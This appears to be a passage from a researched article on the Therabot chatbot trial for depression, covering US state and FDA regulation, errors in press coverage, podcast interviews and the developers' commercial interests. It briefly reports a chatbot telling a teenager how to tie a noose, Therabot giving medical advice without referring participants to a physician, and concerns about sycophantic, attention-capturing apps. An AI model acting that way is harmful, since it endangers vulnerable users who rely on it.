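In April 2025 Jacobson said that the field needed much more regulation, and that releasing even Therabot would not be "judicious" yet. Geisel School of Medicine's *Tech Firms, States Look to Rein in AI Chatbots’ Mental Health Advice* quotes his August comment to Axios on efforts to stop unvetted AI from providing therapy: "I think it would require ... some new oversight institution."

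Illinois and Nevada had already banned products that claim to provide mental health treatment, with fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. Jacobson told Shastri that the field should proceed with "much greater caution," but he also criticized the Illinois law because it gave developers no clear way to prove that an app was safe and effective. He said that legislators wanted to protect people, but that the existing system of care was failing those people.

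The same story shows that a ban on claims can have little effect. Earkick changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care," and it remained available in Illinois. Another app, Ash, blocked users there and complained that the law did not restrict general chatbots.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the obvious federal body to judge the evidence. Jacobson testified before its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025, according to Geisel School of Medicine's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). The committee was considering mental health devices that use generative AI. Heinz later told Valley News that he doubted Therabot would ever win FDA approval, because the agency is used to drugs and apps that stay the same, while tools like Therabot keep changing. Companies that sell directly to consumers have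 even less reason to apply, since they can release new versions every week without meeting the agency's safety requirements.

In January 2026, Jacobson testified against the New Hampshire Senate's *Senate Bill 640-FN* (2026), a bill on AI and licensed professions. As introduced, it would have let therapists use AI that talks to clients only if they took full responsibility for it and reviewed all of its interactions "in a timely manner." Breaking the rule would have been professional misconduct.

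Supporters of the New Hampshire bill shared the fears Jacobson had voiced on podcasts. According to Citizens Count's *Should NH restrict the use of AI in mental health practice?*, a social workers' representative cited a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot told him how to tie a noose. Jacobson replied that the bill wouldn't stop teenagers from downloading AI models onto their phones, but would penalize clinicians who tried to use tested tools responsibly. He said that its review requirements "turn scalable care back into unscalable care exactly at the moment we need scale." He and Heinz also wrote an op-ed for the *New Hampshire Union Leader*, with a headline to the effect that the bill would assure harm from AI instead of preventing it.

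Jacobson's staff had read every message in the trial, but he had always described full review as a starting point. The bill he objected to would have made it permanent, however good the evidence became. It also listed no exemption for research, so a New Hampshire therapist could hardly have taken part in the kind of trial he was planning, in which staff would read only flagged messages. He had seen the same problem in Illinois, where the rule offered no way to qualify for lighter requirements.

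His appeal to scale is harder to reconcile with his earlier statements. In April 2025 he wanted a larger trial before any release, and no results from such a trial had appeared by January 2026. By his own standard, Therabot was still at the stage where people should read everything, so patients would have lost little for the time being under a rule requiring this. He and Heinz have also founded a company to bring Therabot to market, so a lasting review requirement would affect them directly.

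The New Hampshire Senate dropped the requirement in March. Its amended version would have let licensed professionals use AI tools that were "FDA-authorized and/or" compliant with HIPAA, provided they exercised due diligence. This removed Jacobson's main objection, but it did little to address his main concern, because HIPAA protects health information and doesn't require evidence that a treatment works. A wrapper app with good privacy practices could have qualified without being tested in a trial.

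The House rejected the bill by voice vote on 14 May 2026, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *SB640-FN* (2026). Valley News later reported that the bill had gone to a study committee. The Senate's version would have created a study commission, which may explain the confusion. The House committee had voted 11–1 against the bill. In its report to the General Court, the committee objected that the bill's broad definitions might cover useful low-risk tools and that the technology would soon outpace its fixed wording.

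Vermont took the opposite approach in June with a law that, according to Valley News, lets patients receive AI-written mental health advice only after a licensed professional has checked it. This is stricter than the rule Jacobson opposed in New Hampshire, which would have allowed review afterward. Vermont's requirement would be very hard to meet with a chatbot that answers people in the middle of the night.

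## How did journalists present the trial and the man behind it?

Most reporters conveyed Jacobson's caution about releasing Therabot. They were less clear about what the trial had compared, and several reported that the chatbot had matched human therapists, although no therapists took part. They paid almost no attention to whether he might profit from Therabot, though he raised the subject himself within a month of the trial's publication.

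### A rival to human therapists

Katia Riddle began her NPR story by writing that well-trained bots could deliver therapy "with as much efficacy as — or more than — human clinicians." Further down, as NHPR's copy shows, she reported that the trial compared Therabot users with people who received no treatment. Jacobson likens the results to those of other studies, but nothing he says in the story supports the claim that bots could outperform clinicians.

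Medscape's headline, that the chatbot "rivals human-based therapy in less time," was closer to something Jacobson had said. In Dartmouth's press release, he spoke of "potentially giving people the equivalent of the best treatment" in a shorter period, but the headline left out "potentially."

But Medscape also asked Paul Appelbaum, a Columbia psychiatrist not involved in the trial, to assess it, and Awesome Capital's repost includes his comments in full. Besides questioning the use of a waitlist, Appelbaum thought that novelty might have helped Therabot in such a short study, and that people who volunteer to test a chatbot may like technology more than most patients do. He also saw "a temptation" to conclude that doctors could simply turn patients over to chatbots, when staff had supervised this one throughout. The full article explained the trial's limits better than NPR did. Jacobson's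 research center at Dartmouth posted only an excerpt, which ended with Jacobson describing the effects as "huge and clinically meaningful" and left Appelbaum's comments to the linked article.

MIT Technology Review was more skeptical of the industry than of the trial. Slashdot's *First Trial of Generative AI Therapy Shows It Might Help With Depression* quotes the magazine's report at length. The magazine first wrote that the trial suggested Therabot was "as effective as human therapy," then warned that this gave no "go-ahead" to the dozens of companies promoting similar tools. The warning was sound, but the comparison with human therapy also needed a caveat.

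The same report said Therabot took about half the time to achieve what human therapists achieve in 16 hours. Users spent just over six hours with it on average, which is well under half of 16. The claim makes more sense in weeks, because the trial lasted eight weeks and Jacobson compared it with about 16 weeks of in-person therapy.

One Slashdot commenter asked whether the chatbot had done worse than an active placebo, which imitates a drug's side effects. The commenter compared the 51% fall in depression symptoms with a figure of 30% for active placebos. But the 51% is an average fall in symptoms, while the 30% was presumably the share of patients who respond. A fair comparison would use the waitlist group's improvement, which the excerpt didn't include.

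### An answer to the shortage

The New York Times article from April ran in The Star under the headline "This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI." The trial supports the claim that people felt better, and the headline doesn't compare the bot with human therapists. It does hint that the clients were surprised to learn that the therapist was AI, but they knew from the start that they were typing to a bot. The article opened with the two early versions that the researchers called "dramatic failures." According to a photo caption, the technology "may someday help solve the provider shortage."

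NPR and Dartmouth gave very different numbers for that shortage. NPR reported one mental health clinician for every 340 people in the United States, while Dartmouth's release cited one provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. The two figures can't count the same providers, because a group of 340 residents can't include 1,600 patients. The release presumably counted a narrower group of providers.

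The difference between Dartmouth's and NPR's counts affects Jacobson's claim to AFP that even ten times as many therapists would be too few. With that many, each provider would still have 160 patients by Dartmouth's count, far more than one therapist could see every week. By NPR's count, each clinician would have 34 people, most of them not in need of treatment, so his claim would be hard to believe.

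In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of Pushkin's What's Your Problem?, host Jacob Goldstein said that many people who need a therapist don't have one, so the bot only has to be better than nothing. The trial can support this version of the shortage argument.

Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the restrictions in Illinois and Nevada through the National Association of Social Workers, rejected this reasoning in the Associated Press story. He said not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and that offering people with serious problems a bot because of a workforce shortage was "such a privileged position." His objection is partly about fairness, which symptom scores don't measure. But the trial included people with fairly serious depression, and those given Therabot improved more than those on the waitlist.

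### Careful academics and dubious apps

AFP's story in May was mostly about the developers' motives. Under the subheading "Care or cash?" it contrasted the Dartmouth team's caution with an industry in which, according to Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, many apps seem designed to capture attention and make money. AFP said the trial had demonstrated Therabot's effectiveness, but it gave no results and mentioned no comparison group. Readers therefore had little basis for judging that claim except the researchers' apparent good character, and even careful researchers can overestimate their own product.

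AFP also quoted Darlene King, chair of the American Psychiatric Association's committee on mental health technology. She said "there are still a lot of questions" and wanted more information before judging the benefits and risks. Herbert Bay, whom AFP identified as the CEO of Earkick, defended his company's panda chatbot as "super safe." He said it detected signs of a crisis and sent alerts for help.

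Five months later Karin Andrea Stephan, whom the Associated Press identified as Earkick's CEO, told Shastri that the company had never designed the app for suicide prevention and that it would not call the police if a user mentioned self-harm. Both accounts may be true, since an app can send alerts without calling the police. But AFP's readers could easily have assumed that Earkick provided more protection than it did.

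Shastri's story was about state regulation, with Therabot as an example of careful development. It was one of the more accurate news accounts of the trial. Shastri compared Therabot's users with people who hadn't used it, explained that a person had monitored every interaction, and reported Jacobson's view that larger studies were needed. A subheading described the app as "trying to fully replicate therapy," which went further than the researchers, who wrote in their paper that Therabot was designed "to augment and enhance" conventional services.

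Mario Treto Jr., who runs the Illinois department that licenses professionals, told Shastri that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, and that AI can't truly replicate any of them yet. Better questionnaire results would not refute his point or Hillman's.

The story's emphasis depended on where people read it. Geisel News listed the Associated Press story as *Regulators Struggle to Keep Up with the Fast-Moving and Complicated Landscape* (2025). Fortune's headline was about the panda, whose CEO was supposedly "nervous because there's no suicide prevention design." In the text, the CEO, Stephan, worried instead about whether states could keep up with innovation.

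In interviews with NPR, AFP and the Associated Press, Wright consistently saw promise in chatbots that experts help to build on psychological science, and danger in many others. She told NPR that Therabot "checks a bunch of the boxes" and that therapists needn't fear being "put out of business." She told AFP that she was concerned about younger users, and the Associated Press that the kind of chatbot she hoped for was not yet on the market. Reporters relied on her for much of their outside comment, and mostly quoted her on how a chatbot should be built. Appelbaum was the one who questioned the trial's design.

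### How the mistakes spread

Some mistakes began in Dartmouth's press release and others in newsrooms. Outlets that summarized other people's work, including eWeek and The Week (in *How might AI chatbots replace mental health therapists?*), then repeated these mistakes.

| Mistake | Where it appeared | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| The trial had 106 participants | Dartmouth, Maximum Fun's Depresh Mode, eWeek | Heinz and colleagues enrolled 210, of whom 106 got Therabot |
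| The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it | NPR's first version, The Week, Slashdot's excerpt of MIT Technology Review | *NEJM AI* published it |
| Therabot did as well as human therapists, or better | NPR, The Week, Slashdot's excerpt of MIT Technology Review | The trial included no human therapists |
| Some participants had eating disorders | Dartmouth, Depresh Mode, AFP, Shastri | They had a high risk of one |

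Morgan Kelly, who wrote the release, stated near the top that the trial "consisted of 106 people." Kelly mentioned the 104 people on the waitlist much later, as a group the researchers "also tracked." John Moe then introduced the trial on Depresh Mode as a "study of 106 people." eWeek reported that Therabot outperformed the control group in a trial with 106 participants, so its readers would naturally have assumed that the 106 included the controls.

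This makes the trial look half its real size and, worse, leaves out the waitlist group. Kelly gave the total of 210 and described both groups together in a July 2026 article for the Geisel School of Medicine.

eWeek also appears to have shortened one of Jacobson's quotations. In the release, he called the improvements "comparable to what is reported for traditional outpatient therapy." eWeek's version, still in quotation marks, has them "comparable to traditional outpatient therapy." The missing words had told readers that he was comparing his results with other people's studies.

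The release named *NEJM AI* correctly, so reporters introduced the wrong journal name. The mistake gave the trial the prestige of one of the best-known journals in medicine. NPR corrected its story on 15 April, eight days after publication, and Michigan Public's copy includes the correction. The copies at NHPR and MPR News still give the wrong name. NPR did not change its opening sentence about human clinicians, which was the more serious error.

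Joel Mathis quoted that sentence in The Week and credited it to NPR. He also named the same wrong journal, so he probably worked from the uncorrected story. His article didn't mention a control group, and its readers had no way to tell that the comparison with clinicians was unsupported.

Mathis did include skeptics from other outlets. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described therapy as a relationship with someone "who understands the complexity of life." Nigel Mulligan, a psychotherapy lecturer at Dublin City University, feared that AI therapists could isolate vulnerable patients further. But neither was responding to the claim that Therabot worked as well as a clinician, so the article left that claim unchallenged, though it otherwise looked balanced.

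### What the podcast hosts asked

Goldstein gave the fullest portrait of Jacobson, describing him as a clinical psychologist who had written code since childhood and no longer saw patients. As a graduate student, Jacobson built Mood Triggers, an app that tracked people's moods, sleep and activity. About 50,000 people installed it in a year, and he told Goldstein this was more than he could have helped in a whole career as a psychologist. This helps explain why he cares so much about reaching many people.

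Goldstein's best questions were about method. When Jacobson compared his results with those of human therapists, Goldstein established that the team hadn't tested Therabot against therapy and told him, "You've gotta do a head to head." Jacobson also called his trial the first of any generative AI for a clinical mental health problem, and he agreed when Goldstein pointed out that researchers had already run trials of other kinds of chatbot.

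Goldstein also asked why videos used to train real therapists were the wrong data for Therabot. Jacobson explained that "mm-hmm" works when a patient can see the therapist nodding, but not in a text chat. When asked about slip-ups, he said that some participants had described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease and asked how to treat it, and that Therabot had advised them instead of sending them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice "fairly reasonable," but his team contacted those participants and told them to see a physician.

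On Depresh Mode, Moe mostly challenged the words Jacobson used. He began with Eliza, the 1960s program whose users insisted that it understood them, and later asked how anyone could bond with "a bunch of data." He also asked whether Therabot provided therapy and whether something that wasn't a person could provide care. These questions led Jacobson to make his boldest claim, that Therabot was probably already as effective as a human. Moe accepted the trial's numbers without much question, saying "But dang, 51%" in his introduction.

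Moe's listeners asked harder practical questions. Besides the question about "rather sycophantic" chatbots, a listener asked how Therabot was "solving anything" if it still needed clinical oversight. That is a real difficulty for a product meant to make up for a shortage of clinicians, and Jacobson said he planned to reduce the oversight over time. Another listener complained about AI's environmental impact and the "huge biases" in its training. Moe followed up only on the environment, and Jacobson never addressed the biases.

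Neither host asked how much the waitlist group had improved, which would have put the 51% in proportion.

### Did he have money at stake?

In April 2025, Goldstein told Jacobson, "You're not making a company," and added, "you don't have any money at stake." The automatic transcript doesn't separate these words from Jacobson's, but the "you" shows that Goldstein was speaking. Jacobson didn't correct him. Later in the interview, Jacobson said the team was considering philanthropy, a nonprofit or "some kind of for profit structure" to get Therabot to the public. He said they would choose a for-profit structure to reach more people, not to make himself money, and that any version would need revenue to keep the servers running. Goldstein then asked about the cost of supervision and didn't ask who would own such a business.

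Ten days later, AFP reported that the team was considering a nonprofit for people who couldn't afford in-person care, and gave Heinz's view that rushing for profit would compromise safety. It didn't mention the for-profit option, which would have complicated the story's contrast between providing care and making money.

Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026), dated 27 April, announced that Jacobson would receive an award partly for his entrepreneurship. He had worked with the university to license the technology and had been recruiting managers and finding funding for Therabot Labs, LLC, which he co-founded with Heinz. The Geisel School of Medicine wrote in July that the company would eventually roll out Therabot under clinical standards for monitoring safety and outcomes.

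The company existed by late April 2026, but neither announcement gives a founding date, so it isn't clear whether it existed during the 2025 interviews or in January 2026, when Jacobson testified against the New Hampshire bill. Its filing date in a state business register would settle the question.

The NPR, Medscape, AFP and Associated Press stories don't mention Therabot Labs, and neither do the two podcasts. If Jacobson and Heinz founded it later, the reporters had no company to disclose. But Jacobson had said publicly by late April 2025 that the team might sell Therabot, and reporters could have included that from then on. Medscape printed a statement that Appelbaum had no relevant financial relationships, but referred readers to the original paper for the investigators' interests. The Associated Press named the foundations that support its own health reporting but didn't mention Jacobson's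 commercial plans.

The omission is harder to excuse in August 2026, when the company's existence was public. Valley News reported that Heinz couldn't say when, or whether, Therabot would reach the market. It also quoted him saying that his team was "never optimizing toward engagement for the sake of engagement." The article didn't mention that he had co-founded a company to bring Therabot to the public. Readers would have wanted to know that he might soon be competing with the general-purpose chatbots he criticized, though that doesn't make his criticism wrong.
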